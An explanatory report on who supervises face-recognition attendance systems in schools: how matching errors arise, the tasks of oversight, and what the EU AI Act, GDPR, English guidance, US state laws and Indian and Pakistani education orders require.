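# Who supervises automated face-recognition attendance systems in schools, and who answers for their errors

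## How face-recognition attendance works and where people supervise it

A face-recognition attendance system is software that compares a camera image with stored face data and records a person as present. Schools and colleges install it to replace the roll call or signed sheet, mainly to save lesson time and stop students from answering for absent friends. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a school or an education department. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. People still do much of the daily work, because they have to photograph every pupil at the start and sort out the ones the camera later fails to recognise.

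Nobody keeps a full count of the schools that use face-recognition attendance systems. The nearest thing is *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, a world map published on 9 November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International. It includes a planned attendance system for more than 52,000 schools in the Indian state of Karnataka, a Texas school district with face recognition at 32 entryways, and reports of the technology in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. In Serbia, investigators found out that schools had cameras capable of face recognition only by searching procurement data. New York State has banned schools from using the technology. Privacy International, which campaigns for such bans, is still asking the public for examples, and its map also covers door security and the monitoring of pupils' "engagement". The map is therefore good evidence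 that the technology is widespread, but it gives no total for attendance systems. West Bengal's education minister has promised face-recognition machines for every government school, with no date set, according to IANS's *Face recognition-based biometric attendance system soon* (2026).

### From the first photograph to the register

Meera is an imaginary pupil whose school has just bought a face-recognition attendance system. The school first enrols her by capturing her face and linking the stored data to her name. According to the manual for one commercial product, OpenEduCat's *Face Recognition Attendance*, a member of staff opens the pupil's record, asks her to take off her glasses, captures three to five images in even light against a plain background, and runs a test recognition. If the test fails, the staff member takes more pictures. Staff can also enrol whole classes in a bulk mode,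 in which pupils walk up to the camera in sequence. The bulk steps include no test, and two pupils who swap places in the queue could be enrolled under each other's names.

The software keeps a numerical summary of the face, called a template. In the system planned for schools in Telangana, another Indian state, the template would draw on 72 points of the face, according to Privacy International's *Why you should be worried about facial recognition in educational spaces* (2024). Each morning a camera takes a new picture of Meera, and the software finds her face in it, makes a second template and scores how similar the two are. Two templates are never identical, even for the same person, according to *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is reviewing the text after a change in the law. The software therefore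 treats the two faces as the same person, and marks Meera present, if the similarity score is above a set level called the match threshold.

In OpenEduCat's process, a match produces a register entry with no human step in between. A separate log records the match score, time, device and captured image. The ICO's *How does the accuracy principle apply to biometric data?* advises organisations to label such results in their records as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts". A school register normally has room for "present" or "absent" and little else, so only someone who checks the log would see the uncertainty.

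Other systems then use the attendance entry. *Cutting classes is no longer easy* (2026), in the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam, reports that Karnataka plans to let parents see college students' attendance online. The planned system for Karnataka's schools connects to the database that verifies who receives the free midday meal, and Privacy International concludes that a child's lunch will depend on a face scan. Deccan Chronicle's *Facial Recognition Tied To Exam Eligibility* (2026) reports that Telangana has approved the use of face-recognition attendance data in deciding who may pay exam fees and sit exams, though that order covers student teachers and not schoolchildren. A wrong entry can deprive someone of a meal or an exam place, so whoever corrects the register also has to undo the entry's effects in other systems.

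### Checking one face, or searching for it

Face-recognition software can match a student's face in two ways. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether the face belongs to the person the student claims to be. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches the records of everyone enrolled for a match.

A phone app for workplaces offers a simple example of verification. In greytHR's *How can manager mark attendance for a team member*, a manager looks up an employee by name or number, selects that person and then scans their face. Because the manager has already selected the employee, the software needs to make only one comparison.

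A classroom camera system has to identify each face without a name to check it against. *AttenFace* (Rao, 2022) proposes a design for colleges in which a camera takes a snapshot of the whole room every ten minutes, and software searches for each face among the students on that course. A student counts as present after appearing in at least *n* snapshots, and the professor chooses *n*. This number sets how long a student has to stay, and is separate from the match threshold, which is used to decide whose face it is.

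In identification, a longer list of people can make a false match more likely. If the software compares a face separately with *N* other people, and each comparison has a chance *f* of a wrong match, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in 10,000, that is about 0.3 per cent for a class of 30 and about 9.5 per cent for a school of 1,000. The formula does not hold for every product, because some algorithms adjust their scores so that a longer list does not produce more false matches, according to NIST, the US standards institute that tests face-recognition software. A deployer that does not know whether its product does this would do well to search one class at a time. OpenEduCat offers that option, but lists it as a fix for slow recognition.

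### Two errors and one threshold

A false non-match occurs when the system fails to recognise an enrolled person who is present. A false match occurs when it mistakes one person for another. The same threshold controls both, so no setting eliminates both errors.

In an invented example, Meera's face scores 0.82, 0.74 and, in poor light, 0.66 against her own template on three mornings, while her sister's face scores 0.68 against it. With the threshold at 0.70, the software rejects her sister but fails to recognise Meera in poor light. At 0.65, it recognises Meera every time but also accepts her sister. Moving the threshold only changes which mistake the school gets. The ICO's *How do we process biometric data fairly?* therefore tells organisations not to assume that the default threshold suits them, and to choose one based on how an error would affect the person concerned.

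Better pictures can reduce false non-matches without that drawback. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, these errors depend strongly on image quality, so a technician may do more good by fixing the light over the school door than by lowering the threshold. Repeated snapshots also help, up to a point. Rao's design would take six in a one-hour class. If the software misses an attending student one time in five, at random, and the professor requires four sightings, the student is still marked absent in about one class in ten. A student who always sits in a dark corner will be marked absent much more often, because those misses are not random.

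The two errors also differ in who finds out. At a gate or on a phone, Meera notices a false non-match at once because the screen does not accept her, and she can try again or fetch a teacher. Under a ceiling camera, she may learn of it only when she looks at her record or her parents get a message. A false match can go unnoticed. If the software takes Meera for her classmate Divya, who has skipped school, Divya is marked present. She has no reason to dispute the record, and the office has no reason to telephone her home.

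According to a 2019 NIST press release, a second attempt usually fixes a false negative in a one-to-one search, whereas a false positive in a one-to-many search puts a wrong name on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. An investigator would review that list, but an automatic register records the wrong name directly, with no list and no investigator.

### The supervisory tasks

Supervising such a system consists of eight tasks. The last column of the table lists people who could plausibly do each one in an ordinary school. Product manuals mostly leave that choice to whoever deploys the system.

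| Task | What it involves | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings | Setting the match threshold, the list to search and the rule for counting as present | IT technician or vendor; head or education department for the attendance rule |
| Enrolling and re-enrolling | Taking pictures, checking names, replacing old templates | Office staff, class teacher |
| Watching output | Comparing the register with the room; looking for cameras or pupils with repeated failures | Class teacher for the room, IT technician for the logs |
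| Handling exceptions | Identifying a pupil the system cannot settle and entering the result by hand | Class teacher, office staff at the gate |
| Correcting records | Overriding a wrong entry and undoing its effects | Office staff, head |
| Hearing complaints | Answering a pupil or parent who disputes an entry | Head, education department |
| Reporting faults | Telling the people who can repair the system | Class teacher first, then IT technician to vendor |
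| Switching the system off | Stopping it and going back to a roll call | Head, education department, vendor |

Settings look like technical work, and they are easy to get backwards. OpenEduCat's product has a "recognition tolerance", with a default of 0.6, and a "minimum confidence", with a recommended value of 70 per cent. Lowering the tolerance makes matching stricter, while lowering the minimum confidence makes it looser. A technician who lowers both, hoping to reduce complaints, is therefore making two changes that work against each other.

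Enrolment in schools is ongoing because children's faces change. The ICO notes that a template stays fixed while the person ages, which can increase false non-matches, and that change is likely to be fastest in the young. The fullest account of how to run enrolment comes from outside education, in *Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems*, the UK National Protective Security Authority's guidance on doors to secure buildings. The guidance recommends that a trusted, trained person oversee every enrolment, and that a log record who supervised it, what went wrong and whether a test succeeded. It also recommends that staff log failed attempts, consider re-enrolling anyone the system keeps rejecting, and compare terminals with one another over time.

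Staff will routinely have to deal with people the system fails to recognise. NPSA puts typical false non-match rates for biometric systems at 1 to 5 per cent, and warns that people who cannot use the system add to the workload of staff at the door. It also asks that the fallback be at least as secure as the biometric check, because cheats will otherwise use the fallback. Schools have an advantage over office buildings because a class teacher who knows a pupil by sight is probably a better check than the camera, but a temporary teacher picking the pupil's name from a list may be a worse one.

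NPSA also recommends that different people administer the system, supervise enrolment and staff the entrance, so that one insider can't misuse all three roles. Few small schools have enough staff for that, and some products let one person combine roles. In greytHR's app, the same manager can register a reference picture on the spot, run the face check and mark attendance without it, which greytHR tells managers to do when the check fails.

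In Rao's design, by contrast, professors can change how many snapshots a class requires, but only an administrator can change a student's entry. A professor who saw that a student was in the room therefore has to ask an administrator who wasn't there to correct the record. Students can view their record as soon as class ends, though Rao describes no way for them to dispute it. The ICO suggests that organisations give people a way to dispute errors and record how each one was resolved.

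Switching the system off gets the least attention. OpenEduCat puts the control for the whole feature in the configuration menu, so a teacher without access to that menu can stop using the camera but cannot turn the system off.

### Who has the job and who answers for the result

A designated supervisor has been formally given the duty and power to oversee the system by its deployer. An informal supervisor oversees it in practice without that assignment. For example, the head may name the deputy in a policy document, while the teacher nearest the gate deals with unrecognised pupils every morning. Both are supervising, but the deputy may be the only one with the password and may not know how often the camera fails, as the teacher does.

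Planning documents can fail to assign anyone to check attendance data. Jisc's *Use Case*, an older post from the UK body that supports technology in colleges and universities, describes a lecture-room camera whose records would be used in reports to the Home Office and the Student Loans Company. Jisc warns that incorrect data could have serious consequences for students. The post lists six groups that need to be involved, from lecture room services to senior management, but doesn't give any of them the task of checking or correcting the data.

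Responsibility for a task also differs from accountability for the result. The teacher who makes manual entries is responsible for making them properly. Whoever has to correct a wrong register and explain it to a parent or a regulator is accountable for it. A head teacher can make a secretary responsible for the entries and still be accountable for the register. The split is most awkward when a teacher takes the blame for an entry they had no power to change.

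### Deciding each case or watching from above

With a human in the loop, a person must confirm each entry before it goes into the register. With a human "on the loop", the software makes the entries while a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters legally because UK data protection law strictly limits solely automated decisions that use biometric data, as the ICO's *How do we consider rights requests for biometric data?* explains.

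Real products mix forms of human supervision. In greytHR, a manager starts every scan, which comes close to having a human in the loop. Rao's classroom camera runs without a professor, and an administrator steps in afterwards only if someone asks. With OpenEduCat's kiosk, staff step in only when the software finds no match. They therefore see false non-matches, which the pupil would have reported anyway, but false matches go into the register unchecked.

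To catch a false match, a supervisor needs something to compare the register with, and a headcount is not always enough. If the software has marked Divya present in place of Meera, the total is still correct, and the teacher will find the mistake only by checking names against faces.

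## Legal texts: when a supervisor must be named, and with what powers

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to making a school name the person who supervises its attendance system. The duty applies only to "high-risk" systems, which may include a school's face-recognition register, depending mainly on whether pupils step up to the camera or are identified without doing so. Data protection law covers all of these systems in Europe and the UK, but it places duties on the school as an organisation and lets the school decide which member of staff carries them out.

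### The supervisor under Article 26

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). A natural person is a human being, not a company or a department, so a policy that names only "the school office" would probably not be enough. The school is otherwise free to organise its own staff. Article 26 does not specify a job title, a number of supervisors or a minimum level of training, and it does not require the school to tell parents who the supervisor is.

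Neither the deputy head nor the gate teacher in the earlier example clearly meets those conditions. The deputy has the password and the authority but may lack the competence to spot a problem, while the teacher sees the failures but lacks the authority. The school could name both and divide the work, or give the teacher the password and free time to read the log. Article 26 does not mention time, but even a trained teacher can hardly supervise the system without it while settling 30 children, so "necessary support" ought to include it.

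The school as a whole must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and, where relevant, pass information back to the provider. If the school controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. For an attendance system, this duty would plausibly cover the position of the camera and the age of the enrolment pictures.

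The school must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. One wrongly recorded absence is unlikely to justify suspension, but a system that repeatedly fails to recognise the same group of pupils might. A teacher who notices the pattern needs to be able to quickly reach someone who can turn the system off. In a product like OpenEduCat's, that is someone with access to the configuration menu.

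The school must keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A school that deletes them after six months could lose the record of a September error by the end of March, before an end-of-year dispute about attendance begins. If the vendor stores the logs, the school would benefit from a contractual right to access them.

Article 26 also requires an employer to inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A deployer whose high-risk system makes decisions about people, or helps to make them, must tell those people that it is being used. Public authorities must check that the system is in the EU's database, and may not use it if it isn't.

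Article 26 deals directly with three of the eight supervisory tasks in the previous section: watching output, reporting faults and switching the system off. It does not require anyone to correct a wrong entry or hear a complaint. Articles 27 and 86 partly fill this gap. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Meera's parents could use Article 86 if an attendance record from a high-risk system made her lose an exam place, but probably not over a single wrong mark.

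### What the provider has to build

A supervisor can do only what the software allows, and Article 14 of the AI Act deals with that side. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people who oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
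- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build these measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A register that shows a teacher only "present" would do badly on the third point, because the teacher can't tell a near-certain match from a marginal one. OpenEduCat's log records the match score, so the difficulty there would be getting the log to the right person.

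Rao's lecture-room design shows how Article 14 and Article 26 depend on each other. Only an administrator can change an entry, so a professor named as supervisor could not override the system, while an administrator could but would not have been in the room. A deployer needs to check the permissions before it chooses a supervisor, and preferably before it buys the product.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which broadly means recognising people without their active involvement. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Member states and the EU can relax this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate, but the exception does not cover schools.

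The work this creates depends on whether marking a pupil "present" counts as an action. If it does, a school of 1,000 that takes the register twice a day needs 4,000 human confirmations daily, two for each mark. Schools would then have little reason to buy a camera, because a teacher calling the roll checks each child only once.

If the entry alone doesn't count as acting on an identification, the rule applies only when the school does something further, and it protects pupils very little. Suppose again that the software mistakes Meera for Divya, who is absent. Nobody acts on Divya's entry, so nobody has to check it. Meera is marked absent, and the office telephones her parents. The school makes that call because the software did not identify Meera, and the wording does not obviously cover a missing identification. The drafters seem to have had in mind cases like those in policing, where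 a camera wrongly picks out a stranger, and the rule fits a school register badly on either reading.

### Which attendance systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, education and employment. The main guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft in three sets on 19 May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). It later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The draft can still change, and even the final guidelines will not bind a court.

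Under the draft, a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, which a human supervisor doesn't change. The European Commission adds that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring human involvement. One of its examples of a high-risk system is a ride-hailing platform's pay algorithm. Humans formally oversee drivers' pay, but in practice the algorithm sets it and appeals rarely change it.

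#### A classroom camera

To count as remote biometric identification, a system must identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a reference database. A camera like Rao's identifies each face by searching the enrolled templates, which are such a database, so the only real argument is over whether people are actively involved.

To count as active participants, people must do something such as "actively and consciously presenting themselves in front of a sensor", according to the European Commission's draft. Being told about a camera is not enough. The draft treats surveillance cameras on the walls or ceilings of metro stations as remote, and pupils at their desks are in much the same position as the passengers.

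A provider could reply with another of the draft's examples, a "smart corridor" that recognises registered visitors as they walk into a concert or stadium without stopping. The Commission counts those visitors as active participants because they registered and because the system serves solely to let them in. The provider's argument looks weak because, although pupils have also enrolled, a classroom camera does not control entry. It keeps monitoring people who are already in the room and, in most cases, have to be there. The draft has no example of a pupil attendance camera that would settle the point. The closest is a system that monitors behaviour in school cafeterias and hallways. The Commission places that system outside the education uses but warns that it could still be high-risk as remote identification.

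The provider can also rely on Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. If the exemption holds, neither the Article 26 duties nor the provider's own apply. The draft exempts software that checks candidates' identity during a test, because a human proctor still decides whether a candidate may continue. An attendance company could make the same argument for a camera that only records who is in the room.

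That argument gets weaker the more the school does with the record. A system that performs profiling, meaning an automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour, can never use the exemption. A dashboard that predicts which pupils will play truant is probably profiling, though a plain list of names probably isn't. The draft also gives examples of exempt systems for education and employment, but none for remote identification. The Commission encourages deployers to check the EU database to see whether a provider has relied on the exemption, and a school planning to rely on it too should do so.

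Some vendors sell classroom cameras that monitor pupils' "engagement". If the software does this by inferring emotions, the EU AI Act has banned it in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's overview of the regulation, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition in education institutions among nine prohibited practices.

#### A face terminal at the gate

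Suppose Meera's school puts a terminal by the gate and pupils stop in front of it. The AI Act expressly excludes verification from the remote-identification category, but that exclusion does not obviously cover a terminal that searches the whole school roll, because such a terminal performs identification. Under the European Commission's draft, however, the system is not remote, because people who walk up to a sensor are actively involved. The draft's examples include a power plant entrance that compares each face with those of everyone allowed inside.

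So the terminal and the classroom camera can run the same search over the same 1,000 templates, with the same chance of a false match, yet only the camera is likely to be high-risk. The Commission gives two reasons for regulating remote identification: inaccurate results can discriminate, and people feel watched. A terminal greatly reduces the feeling of being watched but does much less about inaccuracy, apart from giving Meera a chance to notice a failure and try again.

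The terminal could still come in through Annex III's education uses, but ordinary attendance is not among them. They are:

- deciding access or admission to education, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The draft explains "access" as the process of deciding whether someone may enrol or take a course, so the term doesn't cover entering the school building. Truancy is against the rules, but it isn't misconduct during a test. An attendance percentage isn't a learning outcome either, because the draft describes learning outcomes in terms such as knowledge, skills and competences.

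Later uses of the data could affect whether the system is high-risk. The Commission treats several linked AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If an attendance terminal sent data to an AI tool that decided which pupils could move up a year, the combined system could be high-risk. An ordinary database rule that blocks anyone below 75 per cent attendance from an exam is harder to classify, because the AI part only recognises faces.

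It is unclear for a similar reason whether Annex III covers face scans for school meals. The annex covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant them. The draft's list of benefits does not mention free school meals, and a scan that confirms the identity of a child who is already entitled does not really evaluate eligibility. The Karnataka plan, which ties the midday meal to the face scan, would raise this question if a European government copied it.

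#### A phone app for teachers

Schools also record staff attendance. With a typical phone app, a teacher signs in and the software checks the teacher's face against only that teacher's template. This is verification, so it falls outside remote identification. The education uses do not apply either, because they concern learners.

For employment, by contrast, Annex III covers AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. The European Commission says that either monitoring or evaluating is enough, and that "behaviour" may include punctuality. An app that systematically records when teachers arrive and shows the head who was late may therefore well be high-risk.

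The draft does exempt one timekeeping product, which collects attendance records that employees enter themselves and arranges them into monthly reports. The product does not monitor attendance, or score or flag anyone. A face-recognition app that creates the record does more. Its provider could argue that the AI only confirms identity while an ordinary clock records the time, but the Commission says it will assess such split designs as a whole to stop companies from avoiding the rules.

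If a school uses one terminal for everybody, the high-risk rules may therefore not apply to pupils' attendance, even though they apply to teachers' punctuality records. If the company sold the terminal only for pupils and the school then starts to track staff with it, the school may also take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 transfers them to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

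A teacher can also take attendance with a phone. If the teacher holds it up to each child in turn and the child looks into it, the case resembles the terminal. A single photograph of the whole class is closer to the ceiling camera. Children who pose for the photograph are arguably taking part, but the draft does not specify whether posing is enough.

### When the duties start

No school in the EU has to name a supervisor under Article 26 of the AI Act yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The recitals mention no change to the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 for these systems.

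If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the December 2027 date, the high-risk rules do not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council make clear that this exemption also covers units sold later. A private school could therefore buy an unchanged 2026 camera model in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to name a supervisor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, and a state-run school will often count as a public authority.

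Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and it covers every AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. It may therefore be the only duty in the AI Act that affects the staff who run a gate terminal. Until July 2026, deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that the people operating their systems had sufficient AI literacy. Now they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures should still take account of each operator's training and of the people on whom the school uses the system. A one-page note to the teachers at the gate might be enough. For a high-risk system, Article 26 will still require the assigned supervisor to have the necessary training.

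A system that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) reports that they have published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no finished European standard that shows what sort of override or stop button satisfies Article 14.

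Guidance for schools may come sooner. The July amendment requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. In 2026 the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on deployers' duties, which would be the natural place to explain how much "authority" a class teacher needs.

### The school as data controller

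Data protection law already applies, whatever the camera's position. The EU and the UK each have their own version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both versions give most duties to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A vendor that handles the data on the school's instructions is a "processor".

In England, the Department for Education's non-statutory guidance, *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges* (June 2026), applies these roles to schools and mentions attendance monitoring as one use of biometrics. As controller, the school decides whether to use the technology and is responsible for its processors' compliance, so a head can't answer a parent's complaint by saying that the vendor runs the system.

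The GDPR requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and people can ask the controller to rectify incorrect data. So the school has to correct Meera's false absence, even though the AI Act's deployer article contains no such duty. The law doesn't specify who in the school makes the correction.

#### The impact assessment

The school must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any high-risk processing. "High-risk" here does not depend on Annex III of the AI Act, so a gate terminal can need an assessment even if the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to it. In the assessment, the school describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The Department for Education tells schools to review the assessment every year and whenever something changes.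 If a high risk remains that the school cannot reduce, the school must consult the ICO before the processing begins.

The department tells schools to map how data flow between people, systems and organisations, to set action plans for medium and high risks, and to consider who has access. It does not ask them to record who watches the output and who can override it, though a careful school could use this document to do so. A school could follow all of this advice and still leave the gate teacher to deal with unrecognised pupils without assigning the job.

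#### The data protection officer

A public authority must appoint a data protection officer, but that role is different from the supervisor's. Under the GDPR, the officer informs and advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and advises on the impact assessment. The Department for Education likewise presents the officer as someone to speak to when a school is uncertain about the law.

The officer must also have no conflict of interests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about X-FAB Dresden, that a conflict may arise if the officer's other tasks involve deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data. Choosing the match threshold or the list of faces to search looks like a decision about methods, and an officer who made it would later have to judge whether it was lawful. Many schools share an officer with other schools or buy the service from a company,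 so the officer is not there when the terminal rejects a child in the morning.

#### Consent and the work it creates

Schools in England also have to follow the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. As the Department for Education explains, a school must notify each parent and get written consent from at least one before it uses the biometric data of anyone under 18. If any parent objects in writing, the school may not use the data. A pupil of any age can also refuse, and need not do so in writing. The pupil's refusal overrides the parents' consent.

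Pupils who do not take part must have a reasonable alternative that puts them at no disadvantage. Every school with a face terminal therefore needs a second way to take the register, and a member of staff to run it each morning. That person will usually be the obvious choice to deal with false non-matches too, but the guidance doesn't link the two tasks or give the person a role.

The right to refuse is very hard to reconcile with a classroom camera. To find out that Divya is not among the pupils who agreed, the software normally has to capture her face and compare it with theirs, which is the processing she refused. The department describes live facial recognition as technology that automatically captures everyone within range, and states that it is "not appropriate" in schools and colleges. It says a school would find it difficult to show that such use is fair, necessary, proportionate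 or lawful. A school may still use walk-up face recognition if it can show that this is necessary and proportionate, though the department thinks it will often be inappropriate for purposes such as paying for lunch.

The EU's draft guidelines would probably allow the ceiling camera under the AI Act, with a named supervisor and two-person checks, although EU data protection law could still prevent its use. The English guidance tells schools not to use the camera, so it does not need to specify who would supervise it.

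### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. To address this, the EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

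In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The tighter limits on automated decisions that use biometric data apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

An attendance entry on its own will seldom be that significant. Refusing a pupil an exam place could well be, and what the human did then becomes important. For example, a head might sign a list each spring of pupils whose attendance is too low to sit an exam. If the head only signs, the involvement is a formality. It would be meaningful if the head could remove names, had the match log and the teachers' own notes to hand, and had enough time to read them. How often the head removes a name would be useful evidence, though a low number could also mean that the list was right.

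A signature at the end may come too late. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a loan. By analogy, the camera's register might be the decision if the head relies on it almost entirely. The analogy is imperfect, because a credit score predicts behaviour while a register is meant to record it, but it gives schools a reason to have a person check entries as they are made.

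Two American states, Washington in 2020 and Colorado in 2022, wrote the reviewer's qualifications into laws on government use of face recognition. Both laws define "meaningful human review" as review or oversight by one or more people who have received the training the law prescribes and have the authority to alter the decision. In Washington the training must cover what the software can and cannot do and how to interpret and act on its output. That is more specific than Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires "training" without listing its contents.

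The American rules are also narrower. They apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which in Washington's law include decisions about education enrolment, employment opportunities and access to basic necessities such as food. A refused school lunch could conceivably qualify, but a routine absence mark probably would not. Washington's law applies to state and local agencies, which may include public school districts but not private schools. Colorado's law, as passed, barred public schools from signing new face-recognition contracts until January 2025, so for a time most schools had no such system to supervise. Either law may have been amended since it passed (Washington's in 2020, Colorado's in 2022), so schools would need to check the current wording.

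The table sets out whom each text requires a school to name.

| Text | Who must be named | For what | With which powers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 14 (Annex III systems, from 2 December 2027) | One or more people with competence, training, authority and support | Overseeing a high-risk system | Interpreting, overriding and stopping it | Job title, hours, who corrects the register |
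| AI Act, two-person rule in Article 14 | At least two competent, trained people with authority | Confirming a remote identification before the school acts on it | Withholding confirmation | Whether "present" is an action; pupils the camera misses |
| AI Act, Article 4 (in force) | Nobody | Supporting AI literacy among staff who operate the system | None | How much training is enough |
| GDPR, controller and officer | A data protection officer, if the school is a public authority | Advising and monitoring compliance | Independent advice, with no daily control of the system | Who watches output and makes corrections |
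| GDPR and UK rules on automated decisions | Nobody by name, but a person must be meaningfully involved | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Changing the decision | When an attendance record becomes such a decision |
| Department for Education guidance | Nobody beyond the school as controller | Impact assessment, consent, alternatives | Parents and pupils can refuse | Who runs the alternative register and handles errors |
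| Washington and Colorado laws, as passed | Trained reviewers, with no job title | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Altering the decision | Routine register entries; how far the rules reach schools |

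## Orders from education authorities and the first reports from schools

Education authorities in India and Pakistan have been more specific than European law about who does which tasks when a school uses an attendance system. In 2026 the Indian territory of Jammu and Kashmir issued a circular on pupils' attendance, the state of Karnataka launched face recognition for pupils, and the Pakistani province of Sindh began a pilot for school staff. The orders show what work an authority assigned, but not whether anyone did it. Press reports give a little evidence of this, but the most detailed one covers only one school on one day.

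| | Jammu and Kashmir | Karnataka | Sindh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose attendance | Pupils, probably without face recognition | Pupils | Teachers and other staff |
| Who has a named task | Teachers, heads, inspectors | A state technology body | Education secretary, heads, a monitoring office |
| Main task | Comparing paper and digital registers | Putting the system into schools | Supporting staff who use the app |
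| Power to correct | Heads take "corrective measures" | None reported | The monitoring office updates records of unregistered staff |
| Penalty | Discipline for false marking and significant discrepancies | Action against teachers for false figures | None reported |

### Jammu and Kashmir: two registers and a monthly certificate

Circular 09-JK(Edu), which the School Education Department issued in August 2026, requires teachers in government schools to confirm that each pupil is physically in the classroom before uploading attendance to the JK Smart Attendance application. The school must also keep a paper register for each class and fill it in at the start of the day and again before the pupils leave. News Arena India's *J-K govt puts students, staff under watch over attendance* (2026) reports that the school then compares the two registers, and if they differ, the head must examine the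 mismatch, record the reasons and take corrective measures. Every month the head certifies that teachers physically verified attendance, that the school reconciled its registers and that nobody marked a fictitious or absent pupil as present.

Inspectors then compare both registers with the number of pupils in the room. They start with schools that report unusually low attendance, or 100 per cent attendance for a long time. The department's top official must inspect one school a month, the two regional directors five each, and every chief education officer and zonal education officer at least ten.

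Under these quotas, an average school would see a district or zone officer about once every nine months. Rising Kashmir's *1.14 lakh teachers mark their attendance on JK attendance app* (2025) reports that the territory has 20 districts, 188 education zones and 18,724 government schools. With one officer for each district and zone, the quotas add up to 2,091 visits a month. Cluster heads will do most of the inspections, because they must visit every school in their group once a quarter.

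#### Whether the app recognises pupils' faces

The pupil side of the app probably does not use face recognition. Neither News Arena India nor Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Govt Tightens School Attendance Checks, Orders Surprise Inspections* mentions face scans when describing the circular. Teachers must also confirm every pupil in person before uploading, which suggests that they enter the attendance by hand.

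The department does use face recognition for its employees, about 114,000 of whom were marking their attendance in July 2025 on the JK Attendance App, which checks their face and location. "Smart Attendance J&K" was a separate tool, one of four chatbots, according to Rising Kashmir. By February 2026 the Kashmir education directorate was encouraging schools to use this chatbot for pupils' attendance (The Voice of Kashmir, 2026). The chatbot may well resemble Maharashtra's "Smart Attendance" bot, where teachers record attendance in an app called SwiftChat, according to Lokmat Times' *Now 'Smart Attendance System' for school students*. Another of Jammu and Kashmir's education chatbots runs on the same app, according to Kashmir Ahead's *J&K launches AI-enabled study buddy* (2025).

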